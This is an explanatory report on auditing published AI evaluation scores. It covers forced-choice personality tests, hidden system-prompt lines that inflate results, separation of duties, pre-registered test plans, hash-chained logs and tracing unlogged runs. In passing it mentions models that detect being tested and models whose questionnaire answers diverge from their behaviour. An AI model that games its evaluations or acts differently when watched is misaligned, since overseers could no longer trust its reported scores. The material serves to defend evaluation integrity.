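In a forced-choice format, the respondent compares two statements instead of rating each one. This makes it harder to look good on everything, provided the two statements are about equally attractive. If one is clearly more attractive, a model told to impress can pick it.

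Okada and colleagues therefore matched their statements by desirability. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each characteristic would be in an adult, from 1 to 9, and averaged 30 ratings from each model. As a check, they had both models rate 100 adjectives that people had already rated in an earlier study, and the correlation with the human ratings was 0.95. An optimisation program then chose 30 pairs. The statements in a pair always measure different traits, and their desirability never differs by more than 0.18 points. Four of the pairs show how this works:

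| Statement | Desirability | Paired with | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect others (agreeableness) | 9.00 | Remain calm under pressure (low neuroticism) | 9.00 |
| Make plans and stick to them (conscientiousness) | 8.75 | Cheer people up (extraversion) | 8.68 |
| Don't talk a lot (low extraversion) | 4.98 | Believe that too much tax money goes to support artists (low openness) | 4.90 |
| Get back at others (low agreeableness) | 1.03 | Shirk my duties (low conscientiousness) | 1.03 |

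The model compares two statements on a seven-point scale, from the left being much more accurate to the right being much more accurate. Counting its choices would not give usable scores, because each point for one trait would take a point from another and no respondent could score high on all five traits.

The researchers instead gave each statement a strength, μ = aθ. Here θ is the respondent's level on the trait, and a is how closely the statement reflects that trait, with a minus sign if the statement describes the opposite. The answer depends on the difference between the two strengths:

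η = (μ_right − μ_left) / √2

P(answer is k or higher) = 1 / (1 + e^−(η − κ))

Each point k on the scale has its own threshold κ, which is how large the difference must be before the respondent moves up to that point. A program then estimates the trait levels from all 30 answers together.

With this format, only 4 of the 45 shifts were statistically significant. The other 41 may not have been zero, because with 50 personas and a correction for multiple comparisons, an effect size had to reach roughly 0.5 to count as significant. The researchers advise caution about anything above 0.2 and report that some models still shifted noticeably.

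Forced choice also loses some accuracy. The researchers had set each persona's trait levels, so they could check how well the answers recovered them, and rating scales often did better. With forced choice, the correlation between the true and estimated levels was still at least 0.5 for most models, but at 0.5 the true level explains only a quarter of the variation in the estimates. Part of the loss may come from having fewer answers, since 60 statements give 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

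Matching by desirability protects against a general instruction to look good, but much less against an instruction that names the trait. Okada and colleagues judged the format's accuracy by how well it picked up the personas they had written into the prompt, so an employee who writes "you are extremely agreeable" into the prompt will still raise the agreeableness score.

### Checking a published score

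The auditor should start with the full configuration, because it may settle the matter without any testing. The configuration includes the system prompt, any persona, the exact wording around each item, the order of the items and answer options, the randomness setting and the number of runs. The auditor also needs the scoring key and the rule for refusals. All of this should come from the run's logs, since a description that staff wrote for the audit could leave out a sentence that shifted the scores. The auditor then compares these records with what the company published.

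The next step is to repeat the questionnaire in that configuration with the items shuffled, the answer options reversed and the statements reworded. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested rewording and reversal on 17 models, using questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality. After rewording, most models kept about as many of their answers as 150 Americans who filled in both versions. Reversing the options changed far more answers. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28% of its answers on the racism questionnaire, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% on the sexism questionnaire, which is close to what random answering would give.

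A score that falls sharply after rewording is suspicious because it suggests that the model learned the original statements in training. If the score changes when the answer options are reversed, that may only mean the model tends to pick options by their position. Staff could still exploit this by trying both orders and publishing the better result, so the auditor should ask whether they ran both. These changes probably wouldn't reveal a hidden instruction, because it applies to any statement the model sees.

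To look for a hidden instruction, the auditor can give the model both rating scales and matched pairs. If the ratings are much more flattering than the pairs, something is pushing the model towards attractive answers. This may be the model's own tendency, so the auditor should also run both formats in a plain configuration and see whether the difference shrinks. An auditor can't score 30 comparisons from a single model alone, because the scoring program needs data from many respondents to estimate how each statement works. Okada and colleagues pooled all their models and personas for this purpose.

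The auditor then tests behaviour. For flattery, this can be as simple as asking questions, disagreeing with the answers and counting how often the model gives in. For political slant, testers often use pairs of prompts that are identical except for the political side they come from, and compare how fully the model helps with each. Jung and colleagues had models write reference letters for men and women, and recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white people moving house. Such tests need a grader and a choice of items, so staff can alter them in the same ways as a capability test.

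Last, the auditor runs the same questionnaire and behaviour tests on the product that customers use. This requires some assurance that the product and the tested model are what the company says they are, which is a separate problem. If the product scores differently, the auditor first compares the two system prompts.

### An invented example

A company announces that its new assistant is much less prone to flattery than the last one. The new model scored 1.6 out of 5 on a ten-item questionnaire and the old model scored 3.1, where a lower score means less flattery. The questionnaire includes statements such as "I change my answer when someone insists that I am wrong". The company says it tested the new model in its default configuration.

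The auditor gets the logs and finds a line in the system prompt that isn't in the product's system prompt: "You are a candid adviser who never gives in to pressure." The auditor runs the questionnaire with and without the line. The auditor also asks the model 200 factual questions that it normally gets right, then objects to each answer without giving a reason.

| Test | Flattery score (1 to 5) | Correct answers abandoned |
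|---|---|---|
| Company's published result | 1.6 | Not tested |
| Auditor, with the extra line | 1.7 | 62 of 200 (31%) |
| Auditor, without the extra line | 3.0 | 66 of 200 (33%) |
| Auditor, on the customers' product | 3.1 | 64 of 200 (32%) |

The line accounts for nearly all of the improvement on the questionnaire. It made no detectable difference to behaviour, given a standard error of about 3 points on each percentage. The published score is therefore wrong for the default configuration. A customer who bought the assistant because it stands its ground would get one that gives in about a third of the time.

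The auditor still can't conclude that someone cheated. The line may have been part of the product on the day of the test and the product team may have removed it later, which the history of the system prompt would show. A tester may have copied the prompt from another project, in which case the same line should turn up in unrelated runs. Or a customer may have asked for a candid persona, and whoever wrote the announcement may not have known that the score came from that version. The evidence would count against the staff if it showed that they ran the test without the line, got 3.0, then added the line and published only the second result.

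If the auditor had found no such line, there would be more innocent explanations. The company may have updated the model between the test and the audit. Han and colleagues found that models' self-reported openness and agreeableness rise, and their self-reported neuroticism falls, after the training that turns them into assistants, so a later checkpoint can have a different profile for ordinary reasons. Randomness in the model's answers, a different order of options and the model detecting that it is being tested can also change a score.

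Outsiders often cannot separate these causes. In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) gave several commercial models the same policy documents and checklist, and found lasting differences in what each model identified. They could not tell whether the cause was training, product design, system prompts or chance, and thought it was most likely all of them.

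A developer can also give its model any character it likes. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* suggests that someone at xAI deliberately steered Grok on trans rights, because its answers there matched Elon Musk's public position. Even if that is right, it would be a product decision, and a test of the same Grok that customers use would measure it correctly. The score would be altered only if staff steered the model for the test and described the result as the ordinary model's.

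### Whether these tests are worth protecting

One could object that personality questionnaires measure models too poorly to justify spending money on guarding their results. Jung and colleagues provide the best support for this objection. They checked whether answers stayed the same and also compared each model's questionnaire scores with its behaviour. For sexism they examined the language of reference letters, for racism the neighbourhoods the model recommended, and for morality its advice on everyday dilemmas.

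Scores on the different questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in humans. Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of 0.47). But the scores' correlations with behaviour were weak or negative. On the sexism and racism questionnaires, the models that behaved worst tended to score best. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism, yet its letters for women emphasised qualities such as warmth and generosity, which earlier research links to lower chances of being hired. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women may trigger a model's safeguards while a request for a letter does not.

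The study used only one behavioural task for each questionnaire and didn't cover the Big Five or political slant. Still, together with the results from Han and colleagues, its findings are strong evidence against using a questionnaire to predict what a model will do. Running a decent behaviour test is a better choice than guarding a questionnaire for someone who can't do both.

The objection is a less convincing reason to leave the records unprotected. A weak test still misleads people who rely on it, and an altered result is harder to catch because staff can blame any odd score on the test. Keeping the system prompt and the raw answers takes little extra work when the company already keeps them for its capability tests. The objection also does not apply to tests that measure behaviour directly, which buyers have begun to ask for.

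### Buyers who rely on these results

US federal agencies now buy language models under rules about political neutrality, which is a disposition in the same sense as agreeableness or flattery. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the Office of Management and Budget, requires agencies to include terms on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in new contracts for language models, except for national security systems. An agency that wants more than the basic documents may ask for the seller's bias tests, the methods behind them and the system prompts. The memo gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example of such a test. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

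The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes a contract clause requiring the contractor to test its system for ideological bias, with prompt pairs where feasible, and to check every year that it still complies. The contractor must also give the department a summary of the results on request. Payment depends on compliance, so the contractor's own staff may produce the evidence that determines whether it is paid, although the department's guidance also mentions independent testing. The clause does not apply to contracts for managing and operating the department's sites.

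The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has changed its approach twice this year. Its first draft, in March 2026, would have let the government test models for bias at any time without revealing its methods, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). Keeping tests secret prevents staff from tuning a model to the test items, but it also leaves a contractor who fails with no way to check the result.

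A second draft, in June, would have required models to be neutral and nonpartisan. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the final clause, in force since 19 October, requires only "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that the government can still run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias in a model's output. They would need to test the model before and after each update, and keep both results, to know whether they have made such a change.

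None of these rules gives an agreed way to measure neutrality. EPIC, a privacy organisation, objected to the June draft partly because it didn't explain how developers should measure concepts such as objectivity. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Without a standard test, a contractor can often choose a test that suits its model, so it has less need to alter the results.

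Published scores are hard to compare. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its newest Claude models scored 99% on its own test of political even-handedness. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on an automated news site, states that the pages the site retrieved did not give the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error. The site ran 36 pairs of its own on two of the models, and an outside model judged them even-handed on 34 to 36. These results are broadly reassuring, but even 36 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 92%, and the site's test had a different design from Anthropic's.

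A few months earlier, the Washington Post had asked six models political questions and found that an older Claude model presented both sides only 57% of the time, The Decoder reports. The two tests measure different things, so the gap between 57% and 99% is not a sign of tampering. The newspaper counted how often a single answer covered both sides, whereas a test with prompt pairs compares how a model treats matching requests from opposite sides. A model that argues whichever side the user requests, and argues each equally well, could score badly on the newspaper's test and perfectly on a paired one. To interpret a seller's 99%, an agency can use the 2025 memo to ask for the prompt pairs, the grading method and the system prompt.

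## Dividing the work between builders, testers and certifiers

A federal agency can get the prompt pairs, grading method and system prompt behind a seller's 99% score and still not know who did the work. If one employee wrote the prompts, ran them and approved the score, that employee could have changed the result without anyone else having a chance to notice. Separation of duties means dividing work so that no one person or team can both produce a result and approve it. In accounts departments, for example, the person who requests a payment does not also approve it.

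Four roles can cover the seven duties in an AI test. Builders train the model. Testers set up the test and run it. A record keeper, who could come from the security or finance department, looks after the log and any secret items. The certifier decides whether the company may publish the result, and signs for it.

| Duty | Builders | Testers | Record keeper | Certifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Do it | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
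| Choosing the configuration | Advise only | Do it | Forbidden | Approves it in advance |
| Holding the secret items | Forbidden | Use them during the run only | Does it | Forbidden |
| Running the test | Forbidden | Do it | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Grading | Forbidden | Do it, by a fixed rule | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Keeping the log | Forbidden | Forbidden | Does it | May read it |
| Approving publication | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Does it |

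Builders who hold the secret test items can train on them, which is what critics feared with FrontierMath. Testers who can edit the log can delete runs that went badly. A certifier who also ran the test would be judging their own work.

Testers can safely grade a test if a program marks the answers and nobody changes its rules after the answers come in. If the answers need human judgement, a tester who did not run the test should mark them without knowing which model wrote them. Hiding the model's identity also keeps the tester from marking competitors' models more harshly.

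### Banks, internal auditors and the EU

Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default. In April 2011, two US regulators issued joint guidance, known as SR 11-7, on managing the risks of such models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April. The same day, *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, withdrew that regulator's handbook on the subject.

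The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the idea of "effective challenge", in which experts examine a model critically and get it changed where necessary. They need the expertise to find problems, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank for people to act on what they find. Banks generally validate a model before its first use. If an urgent business need prevents this, good practice is to tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and to restrict or monitor its use.

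The guidance recognises that developers and validators may have conflicting incentives when they report to different managers, but it treats the rigour of a review as more important than the bank's organisational structure. That is reasonable for honest mistakes, since a good reviewer can find a bad assumption wherever they sit in the organisation. It is less convincing for altered results. Even a rigorous reviewer can miss a deleted run if the person who deleted it also supplies the records.

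An AI developer also can't treat the guidance as a rule, because it isn't enforceable even against banks and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. It does tell banks to work out suitable controls for those systems. The OCC says the regulators will soon ask for comments on banks' use of AI.

Many large companies organise their controls into three lines of defence. The managers who take a risk are responsible for controlling it, risk and compliance specialists set the rules and check the managers, and internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. In an AI company, the builders would be in the first line and the testers in the second. The Federal Reserve says internal auditors at banks should judge whether the validators' practices are rigorous and whether staff follow them. An internal auditor at an AI company would have a similar job and would not normally repeat the test.

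The EU AI Act will let many companies assess themselves. Before selling an AI system that the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must show that it meets the legal requirements, which is called conformity assessment. For most of the uses on the Act's list, such as screening job applicants, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, then signs a declaration. Providers of biometric systems can also assess themselves if they have fully applied the official standards. Otherwise they need an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation approved by a national authority. AI in products such as medical devices follows the procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body too. General-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT come under separate rules that don't require conformity assessment. A signed declaration may therefore mean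 only that the company has checked itself, so an auditor shown one should ask who ran the tests and who signed.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

The OpenAI research teams that pass their scores to a central team divide the work by test rather than by duty as in the table above. A team responsible for one metric may still choose the configuration, run the test and grade it. A central team would make up for some of this lack of separation if it could see the logs and refuse a score, but Forlini does not say whether it can.

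OpenAI told Forlini that it always verifies its evaluations before publication, but it changed Sol's score on the Chrome hacking test to 11.5% after the first version of the Astra announcement. It later said that this figure came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy. A certifier comparing the score with an approved configuration would probably have caught the discrepancy.

The companies disclose more about who decides whether a model is safe to release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the group reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards before it advises on release. If a report left out a run, the group would have to ask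 for the log to find out.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, gives the board of the company's Irish subsidiary oversight of the process for EU purposes, but does not name anyone who signs off the test results. The Preparedness Framework may soon change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI is preparing a new version.

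Outsiders can't easily establish who reports to whom. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) passed on a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and given its work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts, different people are responsible for different risks. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not previously named the executive in charge of this work.

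Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is more specific about who approves what. In the July 2026 version, company experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. They send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to hold Anthropic to its public mission. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

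Anthropic's chief executive is also responsible for sales, and so has a reason to want the model released. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases and receives complaints that the company has broken its own policy. Anthropic has some protection against these conflicts of interest. Staff can complain anonymously, or to an executive who does not report to the officer, and a complaint about the officer can go to a board member. At least 200 employees receive the full risk report, so a false figure would have to get past many people who might recognise it. About once a year, an outside firm also checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, though not whether its conclusions were right.

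Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of one of its risk assessments. Such a review might catch errors with little effort, but it can't count as independent because the builders trained the reviewer.

These approvals all concern decisions about risk. A chief executive who approves a risk report is not certifying that each score in it came from running the stated test on the stated model. The scores in a launch announcement may not go through this process.

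### The plan before the test

The testers should write down what they are going to do before they see any results, and the certifier's team should approve it. An invented plan for a test of 400 items might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Release candidate of 3 March, identified by its hash |
| Items | All 400 private items, version 2 |
| Configuration | The product's system prompt, high effort, standard harness, one attempt per item |
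| Number of runs | Five |
| Failed runs | Repeat a run only if the harness crashes, and keep the partial log |
| Grading rule | Grading program version 1.4, with no changes after the first answer |
| Reporting rule | Publish the average of the five runs and list all five scores |

Without the reporting rule, staff could publish the best of the five runs, which would on average be too high. The average of all five does not have this bias. If chance typically moves each score by 3 points, it moves the average by only 3 / √5, or about 1.3 points. If the company combines several tests into one index, it should fix the weights in the plan too. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) requires evaluators to declare such weights before scoring, record them and justify them for the intended use.

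Test plans often change for good reasons, and often just before a launch. Suppose the testers discover after two runs that a time limit is cutting off tasks the model would have finished. They write down the problem, the proposed new limit and whether anyone has seen the scores. If the certifier agrees to the change, the testers restart all five runs and keep the first two in the log. If someone had already seen the scores, the company should publish both sets of scores. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the testers changed the limit because of the fault or the scores.

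Anthropic's experience suggests that companies should not fix too much in advance. In 2024 Anthropic stopped requiring prespecified tests for deciding whether a model was near a dangerous level of ability. It said that such tests can miss new risks, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. A company can choose new tests at any time and still write a plan for each one the day before it runs. A colleague in the certifier's team can approve the plan in an hour, without involving the board. Testers can also explore without a plan, as long as nobody later presents an exploratory score as a planned one.

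For dangerous abilities, the plan should also state the score that would trigger action. Otherwise, staff who see an alarming score can decide afterwards that it wasn't high enough to matter. Before testing, OpenAI sets performance levels that indicate a model may have reached a new risk tier, although the final decision also depends on other evidence.

### Using the builders' help

Builders usually know best which prompts suit their model, which tools it has learned to use and how much of its earlier reasoning it needs to keep. Outsiders who test it with a poor setup will underestimate it. This arguably happened with the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, which threw away Sol's reasoning after every move.

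Developers' own testers can make this mistake too. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under its safety policy, it found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated the models, but a weak setup on a test of dangerous abilities can make a model look safer than it is.

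It would be a mistake to exclude the builders from testing. They can recommend a configuration in writing before the test and try it on practice items that resemble the secret test items. The testers then run both the standard configuration and the recommended one, and the company publishes both scores, each labelled with its configuration. If the table of results includes competitors' models, the testers should spend similar effort finding good settings for those models, or state that they did not.

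During the run, builders can fix crashes but should not see the scores. Each request for help goes through the log, and a fix applies to every run, including the ones that went well.

Builders may give testers less help when a high score would delay their release. For dangerous abilities, testers therefore need enough skill to look for stronger configurations themselves, and the company should base its decision on the highest score anyone obtained by fair means. OpenAI rightly treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do.

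### How the separation fails

Builders and testers can be on separate teams and still report to the same manager. If that manager has promised a launch date, a tester who reports a disappointing score lets down the person who sets their pay. The certifier should report to someone without a launch target, preferably a committee of the board. An executive may still need the power to overrule the certifier, but should have to do so in writing and send the board a copy.

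Bonuses that depend on a release cause the same problem even when the groups have different managers. A company can base testers' and certifiers' bonuses on something else, such as how often a re-run confirms their results, but some of the incentive remains if they own company shares.

Deadlines also put pressure on honest people. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees warned top executives in e-mails that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The warning was about security, and the article does not suggest that anyone altered a score. But a team under that pressure may also lack the time to repeat a doubtful run.

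Anthropic handled a smaller case better in 2024, when it finished a round of tests three days late so that staff could improve them. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. If the company can't delay a launch, it can leave the score out of the announcement and add it later.

Collusion can defeat any division of duties. If a tester and a record keeper agree to remove a run, the certifier will see a log that looks complete. Separation still makes tampering harder, because one person has to ask another to take part, and the other may refuse or report it. Moving people between roles also helps, since a new record keeper may question an arrangement that the old one accepted. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has had rotating leadership with one-year terms, according to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, although the company's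 stated reason was to balance continuity with fresh perspectives.

Testers often depend on the builders to make the model work at all. An unreleased model may crash, need undocumented settings or run only on the builders' computers. A builder who hears of a low score can say the checkpoint was faulty and supply another, and the testers may be unable to check whether this is true. The testers should have their own copy of the checkpoint, with instructions good enough to run it without help. If the builders replace it, the testers should rerun the whole test under the new hash and keep the old scores.

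### A company of five

A company with five employees can't assign a team to each of the four roles, and its staff will know each other well. It can still separate the duties that are most dangerous to combine. Suppose it has a founder, two engineers, a salesperson and an office manager. One engineer trains the model, and the other, who did not work on that version, runs the test. The office manager keeps the secret items and the log in an account that neither engineer can edit, which takes no technical skill beyond managing passwords.

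The founder is a poor choice of certifier because the founder has the most to gain from a high score. An adviser or an engineer at another small company could certify the results instead, perhaps in exchange for the same service. ProSight's *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook*, an article for bank risk managers, describes outside or shared validation as defensible if the validators have the expertise and authority to challenge the developers. For the five-person company, this means the founder has to agree beforehand not to publish a score the outsider rejects.

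If nobody suitable is available, one of the engineers can e-mail the test plan to an outsider beforehand, which costs nothing and leaves a dated copy that the company cannot change. After the test, the company publishes the scores of all the runs and the raw answers to any items that need not stay secret. It should also state which duties the same person performed, so that customers can decide how much to trust a score if the engineer who built the model also tested it.

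## Keeping a record of every test run that shows later edits

An auditor needs an audit trail to find out what testers did, because a test plan e-mailed to an outsider shows only what they meant to do. Developers often have much of this information already, but not in one place. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the invented example of a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators have to search experiment trackers, configuration files and e-mail threads to learn which version was running and who approved it.

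### What each entry holds

| Part of the entry | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the checkpoint | Whether the tested model is the released one |
| Hash of the items | Whether staff added, dropped or reworded any |
| Hashes of the harness and the grader | Whether either changed between runs, or after results came in |
| Configuration | Whether the system prompt, effort, attempts and limits match the approved plan |
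| Start and end times | The order of the runs, and which computing records belong to them |
| Raw answers | Whether marking them again gives the same score |
| Score | Whether it matches the published figure |
| Operator | Whom to ask, and whether that person also built the model |
| Approval or waiver | Who allowed the run or an exception to the rules, and when |

Some of this is too sensitive for a log that many people can read. For example, the raw answers to a hacking test may include working attacks. The company can keep such material in a restricted store and put only its hash in the log. The auditor can then use the hash to confirm that the stored answers haven't changed since the test.

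The harness should write one entry when a run starts and another when it ends. If it writes only at the end, a tester who dislikes how a run is going can stop it and leave no entry.

The design by Ojewale and colleagues covers a model from its training data to its use by customers, and five of its event types matter most for tests. "CheckpointSaved" links a model's name to a particular file, and "Evaluation" holds the test result. "Approval" records who made a decision, why, and what it covers. "RiskWaiver" records a temporary or limited exception to the usual controls, such as permission to test without a second grader. "Attestation" records a person's statement, for example that testing is complete, and is unrelated to the attestations that secure enclaves produce. The same log holds decisions and results, so an auditor can see whether someone approved a change before or after the score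 came in.

Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small free program to demonstrate the design. It suits training better than testing, since its Evaluation entries hold the latest scores and settings such as the learning rate. A developer would have to add the grader's hash and the raw answers, using the format's free field. The researchers leave the question of whether such a log changes how staff behave to later work.

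### From the harness to the auditor

The design has three parts. Emitters are small pieces of code in the training software, the harness and the release system that send an entry to the log whenever something happens. People enter approvals and waivers through a short form. All entries go to an append-only store, where no one can change or delete them. The auditor interface lets an auditor search the store by model, put events in order, compare two versions and export the relevant part. It can also log each export, so the company knows who has looked at what.

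A company can also require events to happen in a set order. Ojewale and colleagues suggest requiring an Approval before any high-risk model goes to customers. Similarly, the harness could block an official run until the log contains an approved plan.

Emitters are safer than manual entry because an employee who types in scores can enter a false one. No check on the log would reveal it, since the entry was never changed. An emitter that takes the score directly from the grader prevents this. Someone could still tamper with the emitter, so the company should include its code in the harness it hashes.

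### A hash chain with three entries

Administrators can usually switch off the protection on an append-only store, but a hash chain makes an edit visible even then. Here is an invented log of three runs of a 400-item test, with hashes shortened to four characters from the 64 that the common SHA-256 method produces.

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run 1: 244 of 400 correct, 61.0% | GENESIS | 7c1e |
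| 2 | Run 2: 232 of 400 correct, 58.0% | 7c1e | b94d |
| 3 | Run 3: 248 of 400 correct, 62.0% | b94d | 20fa |

The first entry has no predecessor, so the program combines the entry's contents with a fixed starting word and computes the hash 7c1e. It then combines 7c1e with the contents of the second entry to compute the next hash, b94d. It computes the third hash from b94d and the contents of the third entry, so that hash also depends indirectly on the first two entries.

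Suppose an employee later changes the result of run 2 to 252 correct, or 63.0%. When the auditor's program recalculates the second hash, it gets 51c8 instead of b94d and reports a mismatch at entry 2. The employee could replace b94d with 51c8, but entry 3 still lists b94d as the previous hash. Correcting that changes the third hash from 20fa to e073, so the employee would have to replace every later hash in the log as well.

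Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain, because entry 3 then refers to a hash that no longer exists, but deleting entry 3 doesn't, because no later entry refers to it. The chain alone therefore can't confirm that nobody has deleted the most recent entries, although Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying it confirms that nobody has cut the log short.

### Depositing the latest hash outside the team

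A more serious weakness is that anyone who controls the whole log can change an old score, rebuild the chain and leave a log that passes every check, because a computer can recalculate thousands of hashes in a fraction of a second.

The company therefore needs to send the latest hash regularly to someone outside the team. If an outsider received 20fa on the evening of run 3, the auditor can later ask for the entry with that hash. After the employee's changes, the log ends in e073 and has no such entry. If the employee had deleted run 3 instead, the log would end in b94d, and 20fa would be missing too. The hash does not reveal the scores, so even a competitor could hold it. Ojewale and colleagues mention public timestamping services and a log run by a neutral party, but for a small company, e-mailing the hash to its accountant would be enough.

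An employee can still rewrite any record made since the last deposit. If deposits are weekly, the employee has time to run a whole test, dislike the result and delete it. Daily deposits are better, with an extra one before anybody outside the testing team sees a score. The software should send deposits automatically, and the recipient should ask why if one doesn't arrive.

To correct an honest mistake, the record keeper should leave the wrong entry in place and add a new one that refers to it and gives the reason for the change.

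### Runs that never reached the log

A hash chain can reveal edits to entries in the log, but it can't reveal runs that were never logged. A tester can copy the harness, switch off the emitter that sends entries to the log, and run the test in private without breaking the chain. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe a verified timeline as complete only "relative to the stored log".

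To find unlogged runs, the auditor compares the log with records that other people keep for other purposes. The finance department has the computing bills. The storage system records who opened the file of test items. The servers that run the model count tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

Long tests cost enough to leave a clear trace in detailed usage records. The Next Web reports that ARC Prize's 62.7% run of Astra cost $26,098 and its 99.9% run cost $18,817. Either sum could go unnoticed in the total bill of a developer that spends billions on computing, so the auditor needs usage broken down by checkpoint and user account. Because costs can differ this much between configurations, the auditor should estimate a run's cost from other runs in the same configuration.

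#### Twelve logged runs and about forty real ones

Suppose the log for a 400-item coding test shows 12 runs on one checkpoint over two weeks, all with the same configuration. Each run used about 30 million tokens and 5 hours on a rented machine. The auditor asks the finance and server teams for the checkpoint's total use over that period.

| Record | Total | Used by the 12 logged runs | Left over | Runs implied by the total |
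|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1,210 million | 360 million | 850 million | 40 |
| Machine hours | 202 | 60 | 142 | 40 |
| Times the harness opened the secret items | 39 | 12 | 27 | 39 |

Chance can't explain a gap this large. If token use typically varies by 2 million per run, the total for 12 runs varies by about 2 million × √12, or 7 million.

The leftover use could have causes other than 28 hidden runs. Nine runs at a higher effort setting, each using three times as many tokens, would account for most of it, and so might debugging or another team's work on the same checkpoint. The access record for the secret items helps the auditor decide between these explanations, because nine long runs would have opened the file 9 times, not 27. Someone seems to have started the test about 27 times without logging it. These may have been practice runs that the testers didn't think worth recording,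 so the auditor's next step is to look for the saved answers and ask the testers.

If the company published the average of the 12 logged runs, and these were the best 12 of 40, the average would be about 1.13 standard errors too high, or 2.8 points if each run has a standard error of 2.5 points. Averaging does not correct the error when someone has already removed the low-scoring runs. The 12 scores would also be suspiciously close together, with roughly half the spread that chance normally produces.

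This method hardly works for personality questionnaires. A model can answer a 44-item questionnaire with 44 single digits, so an employee could repeat it a hundred times without visibly affecting any bill. The items are also often public, so records of who accessed them are useless. A better control is to route every request to an unreleased checkpoint through one server that saves the prompts, which the auditor can then search for the questionnaire's statements.

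Auditors should also count the runs before anyone cleans the data. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) removed empty and incomplete runs from their logs before studying how several models behaved on hacking tasks. That was sensible for their study, but it would have removed evidence that an auditor needs to find abandoned runs.

### The GPT-6 Astra revisions

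When a company does not release its log, outsiders have to rely on records that exist elsewhere. OpenAI's launch of Astra illustrates how much those records can reveal. OpenAI planned to publish the announcement at 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026. It published the page shortly afterwards, then took it down and restored it later that afternoon. According to Forlini, OpenAI first blamed a bug in its publishing system and then an internet outage. It finally said it couldn't disclose the reason, but that it had nothing to do with the scores.

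An internet archive had saved the page at 2:23 p.m. and four more times by 3:11. The copies from about 5:20 had different figures for five tests. Three of the tests changed again later:

| Model and test | 2:23 p.m., 3 September | About 5:20 p.m. | 4 September | Later version of the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
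| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
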